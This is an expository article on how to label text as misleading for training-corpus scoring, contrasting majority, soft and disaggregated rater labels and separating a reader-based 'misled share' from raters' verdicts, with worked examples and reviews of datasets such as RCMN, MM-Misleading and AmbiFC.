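# Keeping rater disagreement when labelling text as misleading

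## Misleading text, corpus scores and the majority label

Misleading text leads readers to a conclusion the evidence does not support, whether or not its sentences are true. To label such text, researchers usually ask several raters, who may be people or models, whether it misleads. The raters often disagree. Most projects keep only the majority answer, but a line of research going back to the mid-2010s treats the disagreement as data worth keeping. The choice affects how developers build language models, because many developers score the documents in a corpus before training, using programs that learn from labels.

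### How true sentences mislead

Cherry-picking is the most familiar way to mislead with accurate statements. Suppose a company runs ten investment funds and advertises the returns of only the two that beat the market last year. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only those two will think better of the company's managers than all ten results warrant.

Paltering is the use of true statements to create a false impression. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, give the example of a recruiter who has interviewed ten of more than 100 applicants and found only one, Claire, who can do the job. He tells Claire that he received more than 100 résumés and interviewed the ten strongest candidates. Both statements are true, and Claire concludes that she has serious rivals. The recruiter would be lying if he claimed to have three other people he would happily hire,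 and misleading her by omission if he kept quiet when she remarked that there must be other good candidates. Paltering differs from both because he actively influences her beliefs using only true statements.

In the Harvard Gazette's *deceiving with the truth* (2014), Rogers adds that the communicator does this knowingly. Misleading text, as defined above, does not require this intent, because a rater who sees only a web page can rarely tell what its writer knew, and the reader's belief is equally wrong whether or not the writer knew.

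A true figure can also mislead when it lacks the context that would put it in proportion. For example, a writer might report that burglaries in a town "rose 50 per cent" but omit the counts, which went from 4 to 6.

In each case the false conclusion comes from something the text conveys without stating it. The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the classic account of how this happens in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He imagines someone asking how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank and being told that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has said only that the friend has not been to prison, but is also suggesting something, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person to give in to temptation. Grice coined the word "implicature" for what a speaker means or implies by saying something, as distinct from what the speaker says.

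Hearers can work out an implicature because they assume that the speaker is cooperating. Grice's Cooperative Principle is to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point, and his maxims spell this out for truth, relevance, clarity and quantity. The first maxim of Quantity, to be as informative as is required, explains a good deal of misleading text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example "Some athletes smoke", which commonly conveys that not all of them do, because we expect a speaker who knew that all of them did to say so. When a speaker breaks a maxim openly, the hearer looks for a hidden point, but Grice observed that a speaker who breaks one quietly is in some cases "liable to mislead". The burglary page breaks the Quantity maxim quietly, so a reader who assumes that the writer has supplied what matters will take the percentage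 as a fair measure of the change.

Grice's term, however, describes what the speaker does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes implicating something, which is expressing a belief, from inferring something, which is acquiring one. Labelling needs a term for what the reader infers. Implied content is what a reader takes a text to convey beyond what it states, and two readers can find different implied content in the same sentence without either of them misreading a word.

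### Scoring a training corpus

A corpus score is a number that developers attach to each document in a training corpus and use to remove, weight or tag it. No team can read a whole web corpus, so developers rely on automated methods to score it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the process for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The team wrote a rubric that rates educational quality from 0 to 5. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta, applied the rubric to 460,000 randomly sampled web pages, adding up points for each criterion. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the team trained a much smaller model to imitate the large one and score the whole dataset. The smaller model was a linear regression that predicts a page's score from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the page's content. The team trained it on 410,000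 of the sampled pages and kept the other 50,000 for testing. Scoring every document took about 6,000 hours of GPU time. The team rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept the documents at 3 or above, which contained about 1.3 trillion tokens.

The filter did what the team wanted. A test model trained on the filtered text reached 37% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, against 33% for one trained on unfiltered FineWeb. The small model itself reached an F1 score (a measure that balances false alarms against misses) of 82%, but the team computed this using Llama's scores as ground truth. The figure therefore measures how closely the small model matches Llama. It does not measure whether teachers, for example, would have scored the pages the same way.

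Other teams vary these steps. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used 50 hand-labelled Romanian texts and 50 translated pages with existing FineWeb-Edu scores only to choose the large model and the prompt. That model then labelled the larger sample used to train a light classifier. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of English and French models, used its classifier's scores to weight samples as well as filter them. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) skipped the small classifier and had Qwen 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, score every training document for safety using a rubric.

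Misleading text could be scored the same way, with a rubric for how far a document misleads its readers, though this might be harder for a model to judge than educational value. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that broad targets such as overall text quality can make a large model's annotations inconsistent, because the concept is ambiguous unless someone specifies it further. The team chose narrower targets, including educational and toxic content. Whether a text is misleading seems closer to a broad target, since the answer depends on who is reading and what they already know.

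Even a more concrete target leaves a lot of room for disagreement. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited a safety classifier that sorts documents into six levels of severity. When it re-annotated samples, 85% of the documents that the classifier had put at level 3 received a lower score, as did 98% of those at level 4. The classifier evidently overrates severity. But each document has only one score from the classifier and one from the re-annotation, so the audit cannot show which documents the classifier got wrong and which ones careful judges would disagree about. *propella-1* (2026) makes a related criticism, that curation since FineWeb-Edu has relied mainly on single scores that combine several dimensions of quality, and it offers models that annotate 18 properties of each document instead. These annotations describe a document more fully, but they do not record when two readers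 would describe it differently.

### Where several judgments become one label

When people label the sample, several often judge each item, and researchers then reduce their answers to one. The majority label is the one that most of an item's raters chose. On numerical scales, researchers tend to take the mean, which also hides disagreement: ten raters who all give a page 2 out of 5 produce the same mean as four who give it 5 and six who give it 0. When a large model labels the sample, there may be no disagreement to record. In FineWeb-Edu, the model gave each of the 460,000 pages a single score.

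Soft labels and disaggregated labels both keep more information about rater disagreement than a majority label does. A soft label is the share of raters who chose each label, and a model can be trained to predict these shares instead of a single label. Disaggregated labels record each rater's own answer, with an identifier for the rater. Perspectivism is the view that differing judgments of the same item can each be valid and should stay in the data.

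In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish a weak and a strong version of this view. In a weakly perspectivist project, researchers gather many judgments for each item and then combine them into one final label, by a vote or even by a discussion among experts. They might do this because they distrust individual raters, or because they accept that competent raters will see the item differently. In a strongly perspectivist project, researchers keep all the judgments through the later stages of training or evaluation. The simplest way to do this needs no new software. If six raters chose one label and four chose the other, researchers add the item to the training set six times with the first label and four times with the second.

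Strong perspectivism is easier to apply in training than in evaluation. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that a model usually still has to produce one output, and that the field has few ways to grade that output except by comparing it with the aggregated label. A system trained on every rater's answers can therefore still be scored against the majority label.

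*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) argues against the assumption that every example has one correct interpretation. In its example, crowd workers marked how two terms were related in sentences from medical texts. They all agreed on a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split on one about the wartime use of DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were in short supply, which hints at the same relation without expressing it. The paper concludes that disagreement is "not noise but signal", though one thing it can signal is a careless worker. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) distinguishes more sharply between variation and error. It defines human label variation as disagreement among raters that is not due to mistakes such as attention slips, and uses the word "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views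 involved cannot all hold. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works and describes a field that has moved from cleaning disagreement out of the data to predicting it. Practice may lag behind, since a review of research from 2020 to 2025 (Kapania, Posada and colleagues, 2026) still finds annotation practices that treat human disagreement as technical noise.

Plank grants that the majority label still makes sense where raters largely agree, as on whether an image contains a bird. It becomes a problem when an item is ambiguous or when, as Basile and colleagues put it, the real experts are a minority.

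### Ten raters and the burglary page

Suppose ten raters judge the page about burglaries. Five know the town's figures, which rose from 4 to 6. The other five are general readers, who have only the page. These are two audience groups, meaning groups of readers who share a background that affects how they read a text. When asked "Is this misleading?", four of the five informed raters say yes, and none of the general readers do.

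The verdict share, the share of raters who answer yes, is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. The three kinds of record preserve different amounts of this:

| Record | What it holds for the burglary page |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Not misleading |
| Soft label | Misleading 0.4, not misleading 0.6 |
| Disaggregated labels | Raters 1 to 4 yes, raters 5 to 10 no |

A weakly perspectivist project would consult all ten raters but store only the first row. A classifier trained on that row would treat the page as an example of text that does not mislead, regardless of what the developers later decided to do with such documents. The informed raters make up half of the panel, so even if they had all voted the same way, the best possible result would have been a tie.

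The second row shows that raters disagreed but not what kind of disagreement it was. A share of 0.4 could equally well come from ten similar readers who found the page hard to judge. Creangă and Dinu (2024), in *Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews*, raise this objection against ChaosNLI, a dataset that gives a distribution over 100 judgments per item but no information about the people who made them. Even the third row needs a note that raters 1 to 5 know the town's figures before anyone can see that all the yes votes come from one group.

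With that note, readers can also see how much the result depends on which raters were recruited. For the same page with the same wording, ten informed raters who answered at the same rate would have given a verdict share of 0.8 and the majority label "misleading", while ten general readers would have given a share of 0.

The informed raters may be wrong, so their answers alone don't justify discarding the rest. Aroyo and Welty found that medical experts were far more likely than lay workers to mark a relation that a sentence did not express, because the experts knew it to be true. The informed raters here also bring in facts from outside the text. A general reader who answers no may still have been misled, since a reader whom the page has convinced has no reason to call it misleading. The verdict share, which counts answers to a question, is therefore different from the misled share, which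 is the share of a stated audience who come away from a text with a conclusion the evidence does not support.

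## Misleading to whom: the text, the reader and the evidence

Whether a text misleads depends on its wording, its reader and the evidence. The burglary page's claim that burglaries "rose 50 per cent" does not mislead someone who already knows that the counts went from 4 to 6. The same wording would not mislead general readers either if the town had started with several hundred burglaries, because the percentage would then give them a fair idea of what had happened.

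The misled share builds the reader and the evidence into the measure. Take a document d, an audience g and a body of evidence E, and pick a reader r at random from g. Then

M(d, g) = the probability that r draws a conclusion from d that E does not support.

In the same notation, the verdict share V(d, g) is the probability that r answers yes when asked whether d is misleading.

A reader can draw many conclusions from one page, so anyone who measures M has to choose which conclusion to ask about. For the burglary page, one choice is the conclusion that burglary has become a serious problem in the town.

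### Falsehood and intent

Advertising researchers reached a similar position decades ago. In *Identifying Misleading Advertising*, Russo, Metcalf and Stephens (1981) distinguish fraud, which depends on what the advertiser intended, from falsity, a gap between the claim and the facts, and misleadingness, a gap between the facts and what consumers believe. They argue for judging advertisements by what consumers believe, because a false claim does no harm if nobody believes it, while a true claim can do a great deal of harm. For example, a talking cartoon character is literally false but fools no one. They contrast this with an imaginary radio commercial for Eradicold pills, which implies that the pills prevent colds without asserting it. Russo and colleagues also set intent aside, partly because it is hard to prove.

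*An Empirical Procedure to Evaluate Misinformation Rejection and Deception in Mediated Communication* (Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues, 2022) defines misleading more formally. A source S misleads a receiver R about a proposition p if p is false, S represents p as true, and R believes p because S does so. To deceive R, S must also not believe p and must intend R to believe it, or at least to doubt that it is false. A careless journalist can therefore mislead readers without deceiving them.

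The misled share differs from this definition in one respect, since the reader's conclusion only has to be unsupported and may still be true. Burglary might really be about to become a serious problem in the town, perhaps because a gang has just moved in. A reader who concluded so from the page would then be right by luck, because two extra burglaries are a poor reason to think so. If burglaries there happen independently at a steady average of 4 per period, chance alone will produce 6 or more in about one period in five.

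### Why misled readers answer "no"

Readers who are convinced by a text have no reason to label it misleading. Many other labels are different. For example, someone who finds a comment insulting knows it and can tell a researcher. But readers who realise that a belief is unfounded will usually drop it, so those who label a text misleading are usually not misled by it themselves and are predicting how it will affect other people.

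Suppose none of the ten raters of the burglary page thought burglary was a serious problem in the town beforehand, and a researcher now asks what they believe. Four of the five general readers think it has become a serious problem, but none of the informed raters do. The panel's misled share is 4 out of 10, or 0.4, the same as its verdict share.

However, the two figures count different people. The four informed raters who had called the page misleading were not misled by it. It misled four general readers, all of whom had answered no. The remaining two raters, one from each group, also answered no but did not draw the conclusion.

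The match depends entirely on the make-up of the panel. In the table, the rates within each group stay the same and only the number of raters from each group changes.

| Panel of ten | Expected verdict share | Expected misled share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 informed | 0.80 | 0 |
| 5 informed, 5 general | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 informed, 8 general | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 10 general | 0 | 0.80 |

With 2 informed and 8 general readers, the verdict share falls to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the misled share rises to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If w is the informed fraction of the panel, the verdict share is 0.8w and the misled share is 0.8(1 − w), so one rises as the other falls. A developer who recruited more general readers to match the public more closely would see the verdict share fall, which would look like an improvement even though the page misled more of the panel.

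Real panels probably won't divide this neatly. Some general readers will notice that a percentage means little without a starting figure, and will call the page misleading even if they know nothing about the town. The more such readers there are, the less strictly the two shares oppose each other, but the verdict share still won't include the readers who noticed nothing.

### Asking readers what they believe

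The remedy is to ask readers what they concluded from the text and have someone else compare their answers with the evidence. General readers would see the burglary page as they normally would, without the counts. The researcher would then ask them about burglary in the town without using the word "misleading". Someone with the counts would judge whether the counts support each answer.

"Serious problem" is partly a matter of opinion, which makes that last judgment harder. Russo and colleagues had the same difficulty with advertisements that promise sophistication, and suggested looking for a checkable claim that accompanies the subjective one. Here the researcher could ask readers how many more burglaries there had been. If a reader answers "dozens", the burglary counts show that this belief is false.

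A high rate of false belief among readers does not show that the text caused it. Russo and colleagues tested ten magazine advertisements on 82 consumers from the Chicago area, comparing responses to the original advertisements with responses to corrected versions and with answers given without seeing the advertisement. One advertisement described a granola bar as "wholesome". Of the people who saw it, 82% believed that the bar supplied more than 5% of the recommended daily amount of key nutrients on average, when the true figure was 2%, but so did 87% of those who had not seen it. The result was quite different for an advertisement that put a banana at about 85 calories, which is true only of small ones, since a medium banana has 101. With the advertisement, 92% of people guessed too low, compared with 44% without it.

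If the misled shares for the two advertisements had been measured only after reading, they would have been 0.82 and 0.92, and the advertisements would have looked about equally misleading. A misled share therefore needs a baseline, which is the share of comparable people who hold the same unsupported belief without having read the text. The baseline is zero by assumption in the burglary example, but it could be large for a page about a familiar topic.

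Subtracting the baseline misses any text that relies on a false belief its readers already have, so Russo and colleagues also tested corrected versions. When they removed the word "wholesome", the share with the false belief about the granola bar fell from 82% to 56%. They call this exploitive misleadingness, since the advertiser gains from a misconception it didn't have to create. Two of the ten advertisements raised false belief above the no-advertisement level, and four others misled only by comparison with their corrected versions. Most groups had around 20 people, too few to establish that the remaining four weren't misleading.

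Paquin and colleagues ran a comparable test on a true headline. They showed 396 American adults with obesity one of three versions of a website for a fictitious weight-loss drug, Calavert. Every version had a footnote stating that the drug had to be taken with a reduced-calorie diet. The control headline included this requirement, a second headline omitted it, and a third replaced it with the false instruction to "stick to any diet". Participants then rated how true it was that the drug required a diet, from 1 to 6. The average rating was 5.47 for the control headline, 5.12 for the omission and 5.09 for the false headline. Omission weakened the true belief about as much as the falsehood did, though most people in every group still held that belief.

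The result of the same experiment depended on which conclusion participants were asked about. They also rated the claim that taking the drug was the only thing they needed to do, and neither altered headline made them significantly more likely to accept it. A researcher who had asked only about this claim would have found no evidence that the true headline misled anyone.

This design makes it harder to keep disaggregated labels. Each participant saw one version, so the effect appears only as a difference between groups. Paquin and colleagues point out that they can infer that some participants were deceived, but not which ones. A dataset can record what each reader believed after reading, with an identifier for the reader. To record whether the text changed that belief, researchers would have to ask the same reader before and after.

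Questions can also change the beliefs they are meant to measure. Russo and colleagues imagine people who have just seen an advertisement about the pleasures of spending a million-dollar lottery prize. If asked, most would correctly say that their chances of winning are small, but they might never have thought about the odds otherwise. Questions can also make people seem misled when they were not. Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, warns that less involved consumers may infer an implied claim only when they are questioned, and so appear to have been deceived by the advertisement. An open question about what a reader learned from the page probably prompts fewer such inferences than a list of statements to accept or reject.

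Finally, the share of readers who hold a false belief does not measure how wrong each reader is. In their test of a cigarette advertisement, Russo and colleagues counted anyone who overestimated the tar in a rival brand as holding the false belief. The true figure was 1 milligram, and an estimate of 2 counted the same as an estimate of 10. They still used the percentage, partly because it can be compared across advertisements, whereas milligrams of tar cannot be compared with calories. The same reason applies to a corpus score, which has to rank pages on unrelated subjects.

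### Two datasets that compare readings with evidence

Two datasets from 2026 put this comparison at the centre of labelling, but both reduce it to one label per item.

*RCMN* (Reader-Centric Misleadingness Understanding; Yi, 2026) defines misleadingness as how far the interpretation a message encourages diverges from the one the evidence warrants, whether or not the message's statements are true. The dataset has 2,216 instances of public communication from 2019 to 2025 that fact-checkers had investigated. It pairs the likely reader interpretation of each instance with the one the evidence warrants, and labels the misleading mechanism, emotional arousal and communicative intent.

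One example is a post comparing poverty rates under Presidents Trump and Biden. Its figures are accurate, but it encourages readers to conclude that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's raised it, and it gives too little attention to the pandemic, temporary relief programmes and the choice of poverty measure. Such cases are common in RCMN. Of the 2,052 instances with an assigned mechanism, only 330 rest mainly on fabricated or altered content. Unsupported inference accounts for 509, exaggeration for 468 and omission for 361. The sample consists of claims that fact-checkers chose to investigate, so these counts don't measure how common each mechanism is on the web. They do show that checking only for falsehood would miss many misleading texts.

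The dataset separates misleadingness from intent less successfully. Yi found "distortive" intent in most misleading cases and none of the non-misleading ones. But the category covers messages that steer readers towards an interpretation the evidence does not adequately warrant, which is almost the definition of misleading text. The association is therefore little evidence of what writers were trying to do.

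The labelling has six stages. The first two gather evidence from the fact-check article and, where available, the original source. A large language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, extracts the relevant evidence, and people check the result against the source material. In the fourth stage, a model proposes the interpretations and labels. Human annotators then verify each proposal and revise it if necessary. Ambiguous or disputed cases go to a human adjudicator, who decides on one final "gold" annotation. A total of 774 instances received a second check, and 323 received a third.

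This process would handle the burglary page better than a vote among the ten raters did. It would record both the likely interpretation, that burglary has become a serious problem, and the warranted one, that there were two more burglaries than before. The label would be "misleading", although only four of the ten raters had said so. But the record allows only one likely interpretation, so it would not show that the informed raters and one general reader had not drawn that conclusion.

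Adjudication can remove the same kind of information. Two annotators might disagree about how readers will take a message because each has a different reader in mind, and both could be right. Once the adjudicator has chosen, the final annotation doesn't show that both readings were plausible. The numbers of second and third checks show how often someone looked again, but not how often the checkers disagreed or about what.

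Yi concedes in the limitations section that human verification "cannot eliminate disagreement about how different readers may understand the same communication", and that the labels are reference annotations that do not represent every possible reader response. Yi also notes that only 63 instances are non-misleading, which makes it hard to test whether a model can tell misleading messages from harmless ones.

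*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies news previews, the headline and image that people see on social media before they click through to an article. Its dataset, MM-Misleading, contains 6,000 previews, half of them misleading. GPT-4.1, instructed to act as "an average news reader", wrote one interpretation based on the preview alone and another based on the full article. It labelled the preview misleading if the article would significantly correct, restrict or overturn the first interpretation. Gemini-2.5-pro annotated the same previews independently. The two models' labels matched for over 84% of them, and Li and colleagues kept only those.

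The filter therefore removed up to 16% of the previews. Some of these must have been model errors, but others were probably previews that sensible readers would interpret in different ways, which are the most useful ones for studying disagreement. Li and colleagues say that they put label precision ahead of covering borderline cases. This is reasonable for a benchmark that needs clear answers, but less suitable for training a corpus scorer, which would constantly have to score borderline documents without having been trained on any labelled examples of them.

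Readers can still disagree about previews that were kept because two models agreed on them. Three human annotators checked the 1,000 previews in the test set. The models' labels matched human judgments 94% of the time, and the annotators agreed closely with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They disagreed about one preview whose headline described members of the Turkish military standing guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square. GPT-4.1 took this to mean that soldiers were keeping order, and some annotators read it the same way. The article was about a failed coup, so they judged the preview misleading. Another annotator had connected the preview with the coup from the start and judged it not misleading. Both judgments look reasonable, because the preview would mislead only readers who don't connect it with the coup, but the dataset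 records just the "misleading" label.

The annotators also saw the full article and the model's interpretations before deciding whether those interpretations matched their own. Their agreement shows that they found the model's reading plausible, but not how many of them would have reached it from the preview alone. It therefore can't be used as a measure of the share of readers the preview misleads.

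The two datasets also use different evidence. If the headline of the burglary page read "Burglaries rose 50 per cent" and the article repeated the figure without the counts, the preview and the article would leave the same impression. The method of Li and colleagues would therefore label the preview non-misleading. Yi's method would label it misleading if a fact-checker had found the counts.

A model that scores a corpus usually has only the document. Yi tested five models under a similar restriction, giving them the claim and some context but not the fact-check evidence. Between 84% and 97% of the reader interpretations the models wrote were fully equivalent to the reference. The models did much worse at naming the mechanism, where the best macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the categories) was 0.52. The best F1 on the "not misleading" category was 0.39. The high interpretation figures need some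 caution because a model drafted the reference annotations. The gap still makes sense, because a model could guess what general readers will conclude from the burglary page but could not work out from the page that the counts were 4 and 6.

Spelling out both readings seems to help when the evidence is available. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on labels alone, and it caught 75% of the misleading previews in the test set. A version also trained on the preview-based and article-based interpretations caught 88%, but raised more false alarms.

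### Careless readers, experts and insiders

Suppose the burglary page had printed the counts beside the percentage, and a reader skimmed past them and still concluded that burglary had become a serious problem. The misled share, as defined, would include this reader, although the mistake was arguably the reader's own. Paquin and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the reader be justified in taking the message that way. This resembles advertising law, where the test is how a reasonable consumer would understand a claim. To apply the requirement to labelling, someone must decide which readings are reasonable before counting them, and raters will disagree about that too.

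A comparison group removes much of the problem without such a ruling. In the Calavert experiment, 29.5% of the people who saw the control website reported seeing a claim that the drug works with any diet, although the website contained no such claim. Random assignment should put similar numbers of people prone to this mistake in every group, so their errors largely cancel when researchers compare the groups.

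We may learn something about the text from the careless readers who remain. Johar found that inconspicuous qualifications deceived only the less involved consumers, since avoiding the mistake took detailed processing of the advertisement. If the burglary page gave the counts in a footnote and half its readers missed them, the layout would be part of the explanation. Researchers could test this by moving the counts into the headline and seeing whether the misled share fell. It therefore seems better to leave careless readers in the audience in the proportion in which they occur, because people who skim are a large part of a page's public.

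A text can also mislead only experts. For example, a report might say that a drug produced "a significant reduction" in symptoms when the writer meant only a large one. Physicians may conclude that the result passed a statistical test, although no test was run. General readers who don't know about such tests won't make that inference. If 5 readers in 100 are physicians and all 5 make it, the misled share is 1 for physicians but 0.05 for the whole readership. The overall figure makes the report look nearly harmless, even though physicians are the readers who write prescriptions. Russo and colleagues mention a misleading drug advertisement to physicians as a case where few people are misled but the potential damage is great. How much weight to give those few is a separate question from whether the text misleads them, and a developer can consider it only if the misled share is measured for each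 audience group.

This case also shows that expert raters cannot replace the evidence. Knowledge of the town kept the burglary page from misleading the informed raters, but here the physicians' training misleads them, and a panel of physicians might well produce a verdict share of zero.

Coded phrases are harder still. Suppose regulars on an investment forum use "lovely weather in Denver" to mean that a certain company there is about to be bought, and someone posts the phrase on a sunny day in Denver with no evidence of any sale. Regulars conclude that a sale is coming, while newcomers learn something true about the weather. The share of readers misled about the sale is therefore high among regulars and zero among newcomers. But newcomers are wrong about what the writer meant, because they think the post is about the weather. The definition gives an answer in each case, but only after someone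 has specified the conclusion.

The post is difficult to label because almost nobody would flag it. Newcomers see nothing to object to, and regulars believe what it implies. Giving newcomers the evidence about the company would not help, because they don't know the post is about a company. A researcher would need raters who know the code but don't already believe the rumour, or would have to ask regulars what they took the post to mean and check their answers against the evidence.

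## Why raters disagree, and how to tell variation from error

Answering "Is this misleading?" takes several judgments, and two raters who differ on any one of them can give opposite answers. On the burglary page, four of the five informed raters answered yes and one answered no. That rater may have thought the page implied something milder, applied a higher standard for calling it misleading, or clicked the wrong button, and the label would look the same in each case.

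### Six points on which raters can differ

Raters may take a text to imply different things. One reads a claim that burglary "rose 50 per cent" as meaning that burglary has become a serious problem, and another as meaning only that the number went up. Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023), in *MAFALDA*, give the example of a slogan that asks whether voters are for America and then asks for their vote. Some readers will see an implied "or you must be against America", and others won't.

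Raters who agree on what a text implies may still disagree about whether the implication is false, often because they know different things. Helwe and colleagues imagine a warning that people will catch Covid-19 unless they use disinfectants. One rater sees sensible advice, while another sees scaremongering because they believe that contaminated surfaces do not spread the virus.

Raters may also disagree about whether an omission matters. Two raters could both know that burglaries rose from 4 to 6. One might think every reader needs those counts, while the other thinks local people already know how rare burglary is.

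Some raters will consider the author's intent, and may find "misleading" an unfair accusation if they suspect the writer simply copied a police press release. Others will agree that the page exaggerates but disagree about how much distortion makes it misleading.

Finally, raters make plain mistakes. In *DIS2DIS*, Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025) asked prospective annotators to correct the claim that gold is the highest award an album can get, and gave them a passage that described platinum albums, then multi-platinum, then diamond. In 15% of the corrections, the annotators named platinum as the highest award, and in another 6% they named multi-platinum, apparently because they stopped reading once they had seen enough to reject the original claim.

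More context, better guidelines and more raters each help with some of these disagreements:

| Raters disagree about | More context | Better guidelines | More raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the text implies | Sometimes helps | Help only by imposing one reading | No help |
| Whether the implied content is false | Usually helps, if the evidence exists | Help by defining vague terms | No help |
| Whether the omission matters | Helps if it tells raters who the audience is | Help with rules for common cases | No help |
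| What the author intended | Rarely available | Remove it, by telling raters to ignore intent | No help |
| How much distortion earns the label | Little help | Help, with worked examples | No help |
| Plain mistakes | Little help | Prevent misunderstood instructions | Outvote random slips |

Adding raters mostly makes the measurement of disagreement more precise without reducing the disagreement. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out that variation persisted for most items in ChaosNLI, which had 100 judgments per item. Adding raters can remove the effect of random slips from a majority label, but not from a soft label. If 5% of raters click the wrong button, the soft label will still have about 5% on the wrong answer however many raters there are.

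Context and guidelines can also remove disagreement that a developer would want to know about. General readers who receive the counts for the burglary page become informed readers, so their labels can no longer show how the page affects the public. Similarly, if guidelines required every rater to assume that the page implies a serious problem, the labels would agree more, but members of the public would still read the page in different ways.

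A severity scale would show where raters put their thresholds, but Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that finer-grained ratings vary more than two-way labels. They also separate systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation, which it could not. Variation due to raters' knowledge, thresholds or politics is largely systematic. Mistakes are often random, but a rater who has misunderstood the instructions will make the same mistake repeatedly.

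### Disagreement in fact-checking

*AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) presents the AmbiFC dataset, an early large test of disagreement in fact-checking. Crowd workers wrote the claims from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. For each claim, the researchers divided the Wikipedia page containing the answer into passages of up to 20 sentences. Raters marked every sentence as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral, then gave the whole passage one of the same three labels.

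Raters could also show doubt. A rater who chose "neutral" could flag the passage as relevant anyway, and one who chose "supporting" or "refuting" could flag the answer as uncertain. Two raters first labelled each passage, and at least three more labelled it if either had chosen something other than neutral. This produced 51,369 pairs of claim and passage. The 26,680 pairs that at least one rater flagged form the "uncertain" subset, and the rest form the "certain" subset.

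Agreement on the passage labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.815 for the certain subset and 0.206 for the uncertain one. The gap is somewhat misleading because most certain passages had only two raters, who had both chosen neutral. Among certain passages with five or more raters, alpha was 0.553, which is the fairer comparison. Raters therefore had some awareness of where others might disagree with them, but they often failed to anticipate disagreement. Of these certain passages, 11.3% had both a "supporting" and a "refuting" label even though nobody had flagged any doubt, compared with 21.6% in the uncertain subset.

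Carelessness does not seem to explain much of the disagreement. Glockner and colleagues reviewed a sample of the work as it came in and found that 3.2% of it departed from the guidelines, not counting differences of opinion. That figure depends on their judgement of which cases were departures and which were differences of opinion. The true rate may also have been lower, because they checked error-prone raters more often. Raters who reached different verdicts also tended to rely on different sentences. On about 15,800 passages with divided verdicts, agreement on which sentences counted as evidence (alpha) was 0.264 across all raters, but 0.565 among raters who had given the passage the same label.

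To find out what the raters were disagreeing about, the researchers analysed 384 items, chosen to cover both rare and common combinations of labels. They recorded whether the verdict depended on something the text left unstated and, if so, which of six kinds of inference a rater had to make. They then tested how well these categories predicted agreement, allowing for the length of the claim and evidence and for negations and quantifiers in the claim. All six went with significantly lower agreement:

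| Kind of inference | Example claim | Why the verdict was open | Labels | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK | "Can" may mean "are able to" or "may legally" | 1 supporting, 4 neutral, 2 refuting | −0.65 |
| Underspecification | You cannot have a skunk as a pet | The evidence covers only Britain, where it is legal | 1 supporting, 1 neutral, 5 refuting | −0.61 |
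| Probabilistic enrichment | It is rare to have 6 wisdom teeth | The evidence says only that most adults have four | 3 supporting, 2 neutral | −0.56 |
| Presupposition | The Queen Anne's Revenge was a real ship | The evidence mentions cannons recovered from it | 4 supporting, 1 neutral | −0.38 |
| Implicature | Red-eared sliders can live in the ocean | The evidence mentions only ponds and lakes | 2 neutral, 4 refuting | −0.30 |
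| Coreference | Steve Carell will appear in season 9 of *The Office* | "Series finale" may or may not mean season 9 | 5 supporting, 2 refuting | −0.30 |

The passage says that red-eared sliders, a kind of turtle, spend the winter in the wild at the bottom of ponds or shallow lakes. It doesn't mention the ocean. Four of the six raters thought the list of habitats was complete and therefore ruled out the ocean. The other two considered only what the passage stated and answered "neutral". Both answers are reasonable, and neither group misread the passage. More raters would only give a more exact split between the two answers, but a guideline on whether to count implications would probably have brought most of the six into agreement.

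The whole model accounted for a little over a third of the variation in agreement (R² = 0.367). This is a lot for such coarse categories, but it includes the contribution of negation, which also lowered agreement. Two people first labelled 20 of the items in a trial, with a Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.67, and a single linguist then classified the other 364. The remaining variation could come from mistakes, differences between raters or ambiguities that the six categories don't cover. Implicature, the phenomenon closest to paltering, was associated with a smaller drop in agreement than vagueness was. Raters may often draw the same unstated conclusion from a text and still disagree about what its words mean.

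Glockner and colleagues then trained models on either a single label for each passage or the distribution of raters' labels. They scored each model by how closely its probabilities matched the raters' shares, using 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. On the turtle passage, for example, the raters' shares were 0.67 refuting and 0.33 neutral. A model certain of "refuting" would be off by 0.33 on both labels and score 0.67.

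Given whole passages, the model trained on distributions scored 0.826 on average, and the model trained on single labels scored 0.765. Some of this difference comes from overconfidence, since training on single labels doesn't encourage a model to spread its probabilities. Adjusting the single-label model's confidence after training, without changing its ranking of the labels, raised its score to 0.783. The remaining 0.043 presumably comes from what the other model learned from the distributions about which passages divide people.

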